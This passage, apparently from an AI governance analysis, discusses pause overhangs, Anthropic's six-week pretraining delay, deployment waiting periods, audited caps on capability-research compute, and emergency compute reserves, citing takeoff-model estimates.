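4. AI then improves in a jump, which gives people less time to find and fix problems than steady progress would have.
5. So a pause makes AI less safe than it seems to, and perhaps less safe than having no pause.

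If companies can still sell access to existing models during a pause, they have a good reason to keep buying chips for inference. But if investors expected a long pause, they would probably fund fewer data centers. A government could also limit chip purchases directly.

Better methods depend on experiments. A ban on only the largest training runs would leave researchers free to run smaller ones and save the results for later. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang", and so proposes delaying companies' internal use of new models while letting training continue. A ban that also covered experiments would slow the search for methods, especially if researchers can't do much without more compute, as Whitfill and Wu's less optimistic estimate suggests.

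The premise about speed has the best evidence. A developer could probably clear a training cluster within a few days to a month after a pause ended, and in about a week finished weights could reach half of the chips it was willing to release.

The last step of the argument is weak. Suppose a company would have reached some level of AI in June 2028 without a pause. With a pause, it has no more chips and no better methods by then, so it can't reach that level earlier. It may catch up completely, in which case the pause gained no time and people missed the chance to learn from the models that would have come in between. That would be a loss, but a pause that gains even a few months might be worth it. The argument is stronger if only some companies pause, because others can catch up, and a closer race may make everyone less careful.

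McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the danger from AI. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. By these estimates, a one-year pause would do net harm only if the overhang and any other harmful effects raised the risk by more than about one percentage point. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, and no one has measured how much danger an overhang adds.

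### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small real example when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short. He wants to slow AI development but rejects stopping it, and he considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

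The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone that arrival by a median of two to three days, but suspects this is slightly too low. The estimate comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The modelers compare when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without a measure. Many inputs are uncertain, so they get a wide range of possible delays and report the median.

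The delay is so small because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments, improving methods and using AI to write code. Two to three days is about 6 percent of six weeks, so in the model, continued AI development recovers nearly all of the lost time. Some of that time could be recovered through growth in Anthropic's computing fleet, which gains about 17 percent in six weeks if it grows fourfold a year. If the training cluster grew in proportion, a 29-day run would take about 25 days, which would recover four of the 42 days before counting any gains from better methods.

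Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the freed chips are serving customers, running experiments or training existing models further. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 2 percent of the company's fleet, though the largest models may need several times as many. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to the next stage of training anyway. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's disclosure, gives this suspicion some support. It describes three unreleased models, the latest from November, which scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic therefore has a new model that it could spend the pause improving. Another reader replied that someone would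 probably blow the whistle on a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that affects redirection more directly. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If a company would otherwise need a week to move half of the chips it was willing to release, this wait would extend that to three weeks. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout a takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

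Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the wait applies to each new AI model in turn, so each starts helping with research later. They are still modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from one takeoff model, so they would all be wrong if that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research.

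### Limiting what installed chips do

Dean and Larsen propose a direct limit on the share of compute that a company can use to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many GPU-hours it used. It would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their made-up example, the share for capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent. Customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for other research, including safety work, rises from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

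This would be redirection by agreement, and companies could undo it just as fast. A developer with 5 million H100-equivalents that cut its customers' share from 51 percent back to 19 percent would free 1.6 million. If half of those were moved in the first week, about 800,000 could be used for forbidden research before the change appeared in a report filed every two weeks.

Arms control has the same problem. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a "breakout time" of at least a year, meaning the country would need at least that long to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. That would give other governments time to notice and respond. A company might need only days to redirect its own chips.

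An agreement can slow the return of compute to forbidden work or speed up its detection. Using chips that are poor at training, or removing the fast links between chips, would make a large training cluster take much longer to assemble. That wouldn't help if the forbidden work was running AI systems that do research, which is inference. Faster detection seems more promising. Inspectors inside the company could see changes daily, and customers would quickly notice if a developer took away most of the compute that served them. Long notice periods in customers' contracts would also help, because the company would have to wait or break the contracts.

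Auditing also has limited accuracy. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough against a company determined to mislead, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error for a fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents would be 300,000, enough to do 10^26 operations in about ten days at 40 percent of peak speed. An audit like this could show that a company had moved most of its compute away from capability research, but it couldn't rule out that the company had trained one strong model.

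Even so, most alternatives need the same information. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a rule about when companies may use new models is also hard to enforce if nobody can check what all the chips are doing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps on research compute to rules that delay the use of new models, but they would combine the two if possible, because a cap slows research at once and a delay has more effect later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

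*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. Rules that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that redirecting chips to safety work could help even without slowing AI down, but the result depends on an assumption about how much safety researchers can learn from extra compute, which nobody knows well.

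Countries may refuse limits that their rivals don't accept. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the US can't. China has perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents, so pooling all of them would give one Chinese project nearly as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic has. Incompatible chips and scattered sites would reduce the usable amount a good deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models and algorithms to learn from or steal.

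Governments can't yet verify any of this at scale. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI progress, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### Redirection in an emergency

Fast redirection can also be useful to governments. In a pandemic or a major cyberattack, they might want the best AI models and a lot of compute working on the problem within days. Strict limits on chip use could hinder this, so annawang's proposal includes an exception. An auditor could let a company use one named model early, but only to respond to a specific incident. The body that sets the rules would later confirm or withdraw the permission.

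The consortium that opened supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers in 2020 started in about two weeks, but its organizers had to improvise. In October 2021, a US government committee published a blueprint for a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. Computer owners in government, universities and industry would agree in advance to provide computing time in an emergency. A small office would keep the agreements current, organize exercises and match urgent projects to suitable machines. Members would interrupt less important work when the government called on them, so the reserve would not need its own computers.

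The plan doesn't appear to have become a working program with its own budget. A reserve would also be harder to set up now, because AI companies hold most of the best chips and have paying customers for them. Renting 100,000 H200s for 30 days at late November's price would cost about $470 million. The government could pay companies a smaller fee each year for the right to rent chips at short notice, much as the Pentagon gives airlines business in return for promising planes in a crisis. Such contracts would require companies to practice redirecting large numbers of chips quickly, so officials could learn how long it takes.
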